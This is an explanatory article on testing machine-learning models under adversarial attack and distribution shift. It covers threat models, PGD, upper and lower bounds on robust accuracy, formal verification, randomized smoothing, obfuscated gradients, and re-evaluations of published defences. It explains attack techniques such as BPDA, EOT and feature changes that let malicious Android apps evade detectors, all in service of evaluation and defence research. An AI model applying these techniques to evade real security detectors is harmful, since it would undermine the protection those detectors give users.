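# Evaluating machine-learning models under attack and distribution shift: lessons from machine-learning security

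## What it means to test a model under attack or on unfamiliar data

Machine-learning security is the study of how people can make learned models fail and how to build models that resist such attempts. A learned model, such as a spam filter or the software that reads road signs for a car, is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers usually judge such a model by its accuracy on a test set, which works well as long as the inputs it receives in use resemble the test set. Much of the research on machine-learning security concerns cases where they do not, and a model's performance in those cases is hard to measure.

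### Ordinary testing

Suppose an engineer wants a small classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. She takes 10,000 photographs in one city, on sunny and rainy days, and labels each by hand. Then she shuffles them and sets 2,000 aside as the held-out test set, which she keeps away from the learning algorithm. The other 8,000 form the training set, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match their labels. If the finished model labels 1,940 of the test photographs correctly, its accuracy is 97%.

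Holding photographs back guards against memorisation, since a model could store all 8,000 training photographs with their labels and still be useless on a new one. Shuffling matters just as much, because it makes both sets random samples from the same source, D. The engineer can therefore use the test set to estimate the probability that the model's answer f(x) equals the true label y for a new photograph from D, and she can calculate the estimate's likely error. With 2,000 independent photographs, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 2,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, so the true figure very probably lies between 96% and 98%.

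All of this holds only for D. The 97% figure applies to photographs produced by the same process, in the same city and weather, with nobody tampering. Pintor, Demontis and Biggio (2023) argue in *Towards Machine Learning Models that We Can Trust* that accuracy is grounds for trusting a model's outputs only in controlled tests, where the data contain no noise and no interference from an attacker.

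### When someone searches for failures

An attacker chooses photographs deliberately rather than at random. A very simple version of the classifier takes photographs of 32 × 32 = 1,024 grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it labels the photograph "stop sign".

One photograph of a stop sign has a total of 1.2. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.03 typically changes the total by only about 0.05, because most of the movements cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten all the others by the same 0.03, so that every change lowers the total. The total then falls by 1,024 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 1.54, and the answer changes to "speed limit". A tester who only added random noise to the photograph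 would be very unlikely to find this error.

The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. The limit of 0.03 per pixel is the perturbation budget, written as epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the test allows. The test needs a limit because the attacker could otherwise paste in a photograph of a real speed-limit sign, and the model would be right to change its answer.

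The budget is part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Here the attacker wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign, knows every weight and can shift each pixel by 0.03. A vandal with black tape requires a different threat model, because the vandal knows nothing about the weights but can completely change a small patch of the sign. A classifier might withstand one of these attackers and fail against the other, so a claim that it is robust is hard to interpret without a threat model. The same is true of robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack can only give an upper bound on that share.

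### When the data change by themselves

Even if nobody attacks the classifier, the photographs it receives in winter will differ from those in its training set. This difference is a distribution shift. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), the research agenda of a European network, gives snow and an unfamiliar city as examples. The 97% figure is still correct for autumn photographs, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier works in winter.

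Distribution shift is a property of a whole dataset, while an out-of-distribution input is a single item that the process behind the training data would be unlikely to produce, such as a sign half buried in a snowdrift. A dataset can shift without containing any such item. If the city doubles its number of speed-limit signs, they will make up a larger share of new photographs, but each photograph will still look familiar.

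Tests for driving software treat changed conditions and unknown objects separately. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which models had to label every pixel of a street scene. Some scenes showed fog, night, rain or snow. Others contained objects from classes absent from the training data, and for these the organisers scored whether the model's confidence dropped on the unknown object. Across the submissions, the combined score for labelling and calibration had almost no correlation with the score for spotting unknown objects (R = −0.05).

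Attacks and distribution shift can overlap. Malware changes from year to year partly because its developers are trying to escape detection. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, therefore treats drift over time as at least partly linked to evasion.

### Flaws that the test set shares

The engineer's photographs may also have been biased from the start. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the situation it should represent. Perhaps she photographed most of her speed-limit signs beside a motorway, with a concrete barrier in the background, although the city also has plenty of these signs in side streets. The barrier is then a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the dataset but has no stable connection with the task. A model that has learned to identify speed-limit signs by the barrier will do well on the 2,000 held-out photographs,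 because they came from the same shuffled pile and show the same barriers. Testing on held-out data therefore doesn't expose the flaw, and relying on the barrier improves the model's score.

Researchers have proposed hundreds of learned malware detectors for Android since 2012, typically with F1 scores of around 95%, but recent work has found biases that put such results in doubt (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026). F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the share of malicious apps that are flagged. One possible bias is the proportion of malware in the dataset. A detector that catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 95% on a dataset that is half malware. The same detector scores 79% when malware makes up about 10% of apps, the share that *REPLICANT* treats as realistic.

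### ELSA's diagnosis

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is a network of research institutions funded by the European Union. Its publication record (ELSA, 2023) lists Ambra Demontis, Angelo Sotgiu, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio as lead authors on the report behind the robustness part of its agenda. They start by noting that new regulation requires companies to assess the robustness of high-risk AI systems, but that how to do this in practice remains unclear.

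One option is formal verification, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. For the 1,024-pixel classifier, the proof takes one line. The attacker can lower the total by at most 1.54, so any stop sign with a higher total is safe. According to ELSA, these methods do not scale to large networks. They also require a mathematical description of the perturbation, which is hard to write for something like a snowstorm.

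The empirical alternative is to run an attack and count how often it succeeds. This works on models of any size, but the estimates tend to be too optimistic, and the analysis is not guaranteed to be sound. According to the agenda, such techniques "sometimes silently fail, causing a false sense of security". An attack is a search with many settings, such as the step size and the quantity to minimise. With poor settings it finds nothing, and the result looks the same as it would for a robust model. Pintor and colleagues blame the wide range of settings for published evaluations that other researchers later broke.

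Natural out-of-distribution samples take a long time to collect. To get images of driving in snow, for example, someone has to wait for snow, drive through it and label the pictures. It is not easy to tell whether a given input lies outside the training distribution. The agenda also objects that testers usually examine the model in isolation from the system around it.

ELSA proposes a what-if analysis, in which developers list in advance the attacks and unusual conditions that a system could face, then test the model against each. The agenda gives no figures for how often evaluations go wrong, so its diagnosis rests on the informed judgement of people who build attacks and debugging tools rather than on measurement.

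*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research-results site, covers the network's work from March 2024 to August 2025. It lists tools that automate robustness tests for malware detectors, new certification methods, work on the robustness of language models, 11 competitions, and more than 270 publications. It does not measure whether evaluations have become more reliable. Slides from ELSA (2026) give August 2026 as the project's end date and still list the agenda as due for an update in 2025.

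### One contest, several answers

One of the competitions shows how much a robustness figure depends on the test. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, explains that learned detectors quickly get worse as apps evolve and can miss a malicious app that has been slightly altered. The contest measured both weaknesses. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the results, including those of their own winning entry, in *DeepTrust*.

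The detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022. In the main attack track, each app is a list of 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker tries to make a malicious app pass as harmless by changing at most 25, 50 or 100 features. The attacker knows the features, can query the detector without limit and sees its confidence score each time, but does not know its full design. In a second track, the attacker knows neither the model nor the features and must modify the app itself while keeping it working. To qualify for either track, a detector had to raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless apps.

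The table converts the detection rates reported by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues into numbers of malicious apps caught out of 1,250. The drift score in the last column summarises F1 over four successive test periods without an attack.

| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 50 features changed | 100 features changed | App itself modified (up to 100 features) | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
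| DREBIN | 966 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 47 | 0.793 |
| SecSVM | 942 | 187 | 133 | 68 | 146 | 0.771 |
| C-PCT | 745 | 57 | 15 | 3 | 448 | 0.616 |
| DeepTrust | 979 | 541 | 423 | 249 | 971 | 0.782 |

DREBIN, a widely used design from 2014, adds up weighted features, much like the 1,024-pixel classifier. An attacker can work out the weights by changing one feature at a time and watching the score. SecSVM helps somewhat by spreading the weight more evenly, so that a few features can't decide the outcome on their own.

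The most instructive row is C-PCT, a neural network that learns from data in successive batches. With a nominal budget of 100 features in both cases, it catches 3 malicious apps under one threat model and 448 under the other. Neither number is a definitive measure of C-PCT's robustness. The lower figure may understate how many it would catch in practice, because an attack on the feature list may produce a combination that no working app could have. The higher figure was measured against an attacker who knows nothing about the detector.

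ELSA hoped such a benchmark would show whether defences against attack also help against drift. The early evidence is discouraging, because DREBIN ranks first under drift but last under the strongest feature attack. However, this evidence comes from a handful of detectors in one contest, and DeepTrust did well at both.

### What the law requires

The regulation ELSA had in view is the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its Article 15 covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must resist errors and faults as far as possible and, where appropriate, have safeguards against attacks, including adversarial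 examples and the poisoning of training data. The article does not specify which attacks to test, what budget to give the attacker, or what result counts as a pass. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards should supply the missing detail, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the October 2026 update, they had published one standard,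 on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### Four parts of an evaluation framework

ELSA's agenda calls for a framework for assessing robustness but does not list its parts. As a working definition, such a framework consists of stated test conditions, a way to produce inputs for them, a score, and a check that the test worked. For the road-sign classifier under attack, the condition is the threat model with its budget of 0.03, the attack produces the inputs, and the score is the share of signs the model still labels correctly. For the same classifier in winter, the condition is snow, a camera crew collects the inputs, and the score can again be accuracy.

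The check is the easiest part to leave out. In the winter test, a second person might confirm the labels, since a sign under snow is easy to mislabel. In the attack test, the check is to make sure that the attack can find adversarial examples where they exist, for instance by running it first on a model with a known weakness. The malware contest had explicit conditions, inputs and scores. Its rules, as Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues set them out, required detectors to stay within a 1% limit on false alarms to enter, but set no entry requirement for the attack. This matters for the winning entry, DeepTrust, which passes each app through a sequence of differently trained models. Its designers credit its robustness to the difficulty an attacker has in telling which model produced the answer. At the largest budget, 100 changes, DeepTrust still caught 249 malicious apps. There may have been no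 successful disguises for these apps within that budget, or the attack may have failed to find them.

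## Why an attack can only set an upper limit on robustness

The attack behind DeepTrust's result may have missed some successful disguises, and the same doubt applies to every robustness figure that comes from an attack. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy.

### The worst case and the average

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the model. S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows, for example every δ that moves each pixel by at most ε. Over a test set of n images, robust accuracy is

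RA = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in S of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. An image counts only if the model is right for every δ in S, because the formula takes the minimum over δ. A test with random noise averages over δ instead. A minimum can't be larger than an average, so robust accuracy never exceeds accuracy under noise from the same set.

Accuracy under random noise can be practically 100% when robust accuracy is zero, as it is for the 1,024-pixel classifier on its stop-sign photograph. Random changes of 0.03 per pixel would make the classifier misread the sign only if the noise landed 25 standard deviations from its average. The effect of random changes grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the effect of an attacker's changes grows with the number of pixels itself. With 1,024 pixels, the attacker's changes therefore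 have 32 times the effect of noise. With the 150,528 colour values of a typical input from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same arithmetic gives a factor of 388.

### How projected gradient descent works

Searching for an error directly is hard, because 1[…] stays at 1 until the answer flips and gives no hint of which way to go. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the model's loss L instead, a number that rises as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. The attacker then looks for the δ in S that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, where θ stands for the model's weights. The standard way to search on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD):

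xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the signs, and move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
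5. Repeat until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out, then try again from other random points.

On the 1,024-pixel classifier, the gradient has the same signs at every image. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, the search therefore reaches the worst possible image in at most six steps from any starting point. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though a worse image exists elsewhere.

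To examine how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five example images. The runs ended at widely separated images, but the final losses were very similar and had no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss. Their model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They published the model and invited others to attack it, which was sensible because 46% was only an upper limit on its robustness.

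### What a failed attack proves

The argument for calling it an upper limit has three premises:

- A model is robust on an image only if it gives the right answer for every allowed version of that image.
- An attack examines only some of the allowed versions.
- One allowed version that the model gets wrong is enough to show that it is not robust on that image.

A successful attack proves that the model can be made to fail on an input, but a model that withstands the attack may still fail on a version of the input that the attack never examined.

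Robustness covers every allowed version of an input by definition, but one could choose another definition. Mądry and colleagues point to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. By analogy, an adversarial example that nobody can find might not matter. A failed attack would then be stronger evidence of robustness, but it still wouldn't prove it, because the definition would cover every feasible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

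An attack usually tests only a tiny fraction of the allowed versions of an input. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, a budget of 0.03 allows a change of up to seven levels either way, which gives 15 possible values. For 1,024 pixels, that makes about 10¹²⁰⁴ images. A PGD run with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts tests 100,000 of them. Sometimes, though, it is possible to rule out every allowed change. On the linear classifier, PGD provably finds the worst case, so its failure would prove that no allowed change works. A tester could also try all 1,461,078 single-feature changes to an app in the malware contest, although pairs of features would already require about a trillion tests.

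Researchers have also built cases in which attacks fail even though the model is unsafe. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe SoundnessBench, a set of test problems whose designers hid adversarial examples where they are hard to find with PGD. Every problem in the 2025 version had a hidden adversarial example.

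A failed attack can still be evidence of robustness. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an image has an adversarial example. If the attack succeeds on 95% of the images that have one, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If it succeeds on only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 44%. Testers rarely know this success rate, and a defence can reduce it without making the model safer, for instance by making the gradients uninformative.

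A successful attack is conclusive only if the adversarial example is genuine. The altered image has to stay within the budget and keep its true label, and the model has to misclassify it when someone else runs it. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same input produce different outputs on different hardware, so that an error on one machine disappeared on another. The organisers of the 2026 contest tightened the check by requiring the input to respect the stated limits exactly (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If the output misses the condition for an error by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers do not use the example to overrule another tool's proof.

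### Upper and lower limits together

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then breaks 420 of those. The remaining 480 might all be safe, so robust accuracy is at most 48%. A verification tool proves that 350 of them have no adversarial example within the budget, so robust accuracy is at least 35%. Later, a better attack breaks 60 more, which lowers the upper limit to 42%.

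| Stage | Wrong without attack | Attack succeeded | Undecided | Proved safe | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0–90% |
| First attack | 100 | 420 | 480 | 0 | 0–48% |
| Verification | 100 | 420 | 130 | 350 | 35–48% |
| Better attack | 100 | 480 | 70 | 350 | 35–42% |

The model is the same in every row. The 60 newly broken images must come from the 130 undecided ones, because no attack can break an image with a valid proof. The limits apply to these 1,000 images. An estimate for new images from the same source also has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points.

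Comparing models requires both an upper and a lower limit on each model's accuracy under attack. An upper limit of 45% alone doesn't show whether a model is more or less robust than another. Without a lower limit, a weak attack also makes a model look more robust, which is a problem when the people who propose a defence choose the attack.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot argue that a test that finds n failures shows there are at least n, whereas a security guarantee has to show there are at most n. This argument contradicts their claim, made when recommending their CleverHans library of reference attacks, that high accuracy against one of these attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". Using a reference attack reduces the risk of a coding mistake, but other attacks could still find failures that it misses.

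### How verification supplies the lower limit

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether an adversarial example exists. A conservative method either certifies an image as safe or leaves it uncertified, and it may leave a safe image uncertified.

A verification method can fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is. Consider a network with one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the final score is 1.5 minus both outputs. A positive score is the right answer. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a method that bounds them separately concludes only that the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and it cannot prove that the score is always positive. But the two neurons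 are never active together. If the method splits the range at zero and treats each half separately, one neuron outputs 0 in each half, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves that the network is right for every allowed x.

The best tools in the 2026 contest use a graphics processor to compute bounds layer by layer through a network, and they split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. But k splits can produce 2ᵏ cases, so tools run out of time.

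Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 test images on each network. The budgets are in brightness levels out of 255, so 8/255 is close to the 0.03 in the road-sign example. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and its images are somewhat larger than those in CIFAR-10. The upper end of each range counts both the proved and the undecided images.

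| Images and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved safe | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
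| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

At 8/255, the share of images proved robust is close to the upper limit, and both are low. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower proved share but the higher upper limit, so it may be more robust than the other network and just harder to verify. Its 1,433 undecided images alone took nearly 17 days of computing time.

The networks in the contest's other problems vary widely in size. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 images within 100 seconds each, proving 127 robust and finding adversarial examples for 33. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this test and left out images that CROWN, a simpler method, could verify. The vision transformers, which use the architecture behind language models, have at most 76,000 parameters and are tested with a budget of 1/255. One image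 network has 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions are about it, and some of those concern changes to a single pixel.

A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. In the main track, they counted one answer from α,β-CROWN that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Problems with known answers, such as those in SoundnessBench, help expose such faults. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that others can check.

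### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large to verify this way, one can build a new classifier around the old one. Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks the base model f for its answer, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent answer. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues prove that g keeps its answer for every change shorter than

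R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5. The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels.

The proof uses the worst base model consistent with the measured probabilities. A change δ moves the centre of the noise, and with two classes the worst model is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. For that model, the probability of the top class drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is also the value the formula for R gives when p_B = 1 − p_A.

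We can check the guarantee on the stop sign with a total of 1.2. Noise with σ = 0.5 on every pixel gives the total a standard deviation of 0.8, so it stays positive with probability Φ(1.2/0.8), or 93.3%. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The attack that shifted every pixel by 0.03 has a length of 0.03 × 32 = 0.96, so it correctly falls outside the guarantee.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from samples. As *Position* (2025) sets out, they then use the formula with a lower confidence bound on the top class's probability and an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius R. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the strongest bound at 99.9% confidence is p_A ≥ 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. More noise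 raises this limit but makes images harder to recognise.

Smoothing makes no assumptions about the base model's architecture, so in principle it works for models of any size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy without an attack. Certification is slow because the model must run many times on each image. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each, and trains a second network to predict the result instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports nearly ten times faster certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with higher certified accuracy.

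The budget is still small. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, allows each value to change by a third of one brightness level, whereas a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of about 12. The certificate also applies only to g, so a company that deploys f alone gets no guarantee.

### Are small changes the right thing to test?

Some security researchers think this effort goes into the wrong problem. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that adversarial examples of the usual kind are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments". Most attackers can't adjust individual pixels, and they don't have to keep their changes small. They can project a false stop sign or lane marking onto a road, which in one experiment made a self-driving car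 stop or leave its lane. Evtimov and colleagues often found weaknesses in the code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, add that researchers assume attackers have too much knowledge and access. They examine a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. The attacker has a copy of the model and, in the weaker version of the attack, knows 30% of the week's access records, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 entries in a week. Anyone with enough access to obtain the model and that many records could probably bypass the detector altogether.

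If an attacker has to probe a system first, the system can respond. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software, and they suggest cutting off users who send several suspicious inputs. They also found that physical adversarial objects in video fooled the model in some frames but not others, and this inconsistency could serve as a warning.

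Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the objection into a calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and a robust model would be less accurate by z. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks cause no extra errors in the robust one. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth using only when z is below A × p. With A = 95% and p = 1%, z must be below 0.95 percentage points, and the extra cost of training the robust model lowers that limit further.

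The result depends heavily on how much each kind of error costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A fraudulent loan may cost far more than an honest mistake. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points under their equation, and at a hundred times as much, 47.7 points. However, the certified networks above fall far short of the idealised robust model in the calculation. Whether a robust model is worthwhile therefore depends on the application, and deciding requires an estimate of how often attacks would succeed against each model.

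Passing a small-change test is necessary, but not sufficient, for security against an attacker who can make small changes as well as larger ones. Robust accuracy is measured under the worst change allowed, so allowing more changes can't raise it. Since the small changes are a subset of what this attacker can do, robust accuracy against small changes is an upper limit on robust accuracy against the attacker.

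Small changes also make errors easy to identify. As Goodfellow and Papernot explain, people agree that a slightly altered image should keep its label, so a model that gives it a different one is clearly wrong. The full region in which the label should stay the same is larger and has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to specify.

The subset argument applies only if the attacker can make the changes being tested. A vandal with tape can't shift every pixel by 0.03, so a model could fail the pixel test yet withstand the tape. Evaluating the model against that attacker requires a test with tape. Safeguards around the model don't remove the need for testing either. If a team tries to get past a query limit and fails, the system may be secure, or the team may have missed a way in, such as searching offline on a copy of the model.

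## Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

A defence can spoil a model's gradient without removing the weakness, so an attack that follows gradients can miss a nearby adversarial example. Suppose a model takes a single input x between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel. It rounds x to 0 or 1 and computes the score 1 − 2 · round(x), where a positive score means "stop sign". At x = 0.4 the score is 1. An attacker who may move x by up to 0.2 can reach x = 0.6, where the score is −1, so an adversarial example exists.

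PGD doesn't find this adversarial example, because the score is flat on both sides of 0.5. The gradient is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined, so x stays at 0.4 however many steps the attack takes. A random start would help, since a quarter of the allowed values lie above 0.5, but it would rarely help on a full-sized image. A tester who relied on PGD would count the model as robust on this input. An attacker with no access to the gradient could still find a value that changes the answer in a few tries, by submitting different values of x and watching the output.

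### How gradients go missing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Obfuscated gradients are missing, random or uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Gradient masking, an older and broader term, also covers models that acquire misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

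Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic can too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data. These networks often gave one of their two answers a probability of exactly 1, and the study traced the zero gradients to floating-point arithmetic. A different loss function solved the problem.

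Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices each time it runs, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The gradient from one run then depends on that run's choices, and the gradient from the next may point in a different direction.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a defence that passes the image through a network many times before classifying it. The gradient is a product with one factor for each stage. If each of 150 stages halves the gradient, about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of its original value remains, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each stage doubles it, the result is too large to store in 32 bits.

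Gradients can also be useless to an attacker when none of these causes is present. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with a small trainable network placed in front of it. Every part was differentiable and none seemed likely to make gradients vanish, but gradient attacks failed to an unusual degree. The paper attributes this to gradient masking.

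### Two standard corrections

An attacker can get around a shattered gradient by replacing the step that causes it with a differentiable approximation, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In the rounding model, round(x) is roughly x, so the attacker treats its slope as 1. The slope of the score is then −2, so raising x lowers the score. Two steps of 0.1 take x from 0.4 to 0.6, and the real model, which still rounds, gives the wrong answer.

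BPDA still runs the real defence on the forward pass at every step. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because the gradient it follows at each step is slightly inaccurate.

For randomness, the correction is to average. If t is a random transformation of the input, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

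∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by averaging over many runs of the model at each step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 400 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, which makes the sign correct 98% of the time.

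A stand-in can also replace a whole chain of computation whose gradient vanishes. Alternatively, the attacker can avoid differentiating through the chain by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

### Three re-evaluations

By 2017, many attempts to make networks classify altered images correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the ten methods from the first seven papers to propose detectors. They used three kinds of attacker: one who was unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but not its trained parameters. For the fully informed attacker, they tailored the attack's loss function to the detector, to search for images that would both fool the classifier and pass as natural.

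All ten methods failed against this attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One method had seemed to work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the attack had slightly changed the border pixels, which are almost always black in real images. On colour photographs, which have no such border, the method could not distinguish attacked images from real ones.

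The strongest detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They worked out that their loss function was poorly suited to gradient descent, wrote another, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

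Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over those choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The claims of the other two defences held up. Both used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

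In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether better testing had solved the problem. By their account, the share of new defences tested with tailored attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, aiming for variety and taking only one where several shared an idea. They reported every result. All thirteen defences were substantially weaker than their designers had claimed, and most were no more robust than a comparable model without the defence. The attacks used only known techniques, so Tramèr and colleagues blame poor method rather than a lack of tools, although they also note that three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit analysis of tailored attacks.

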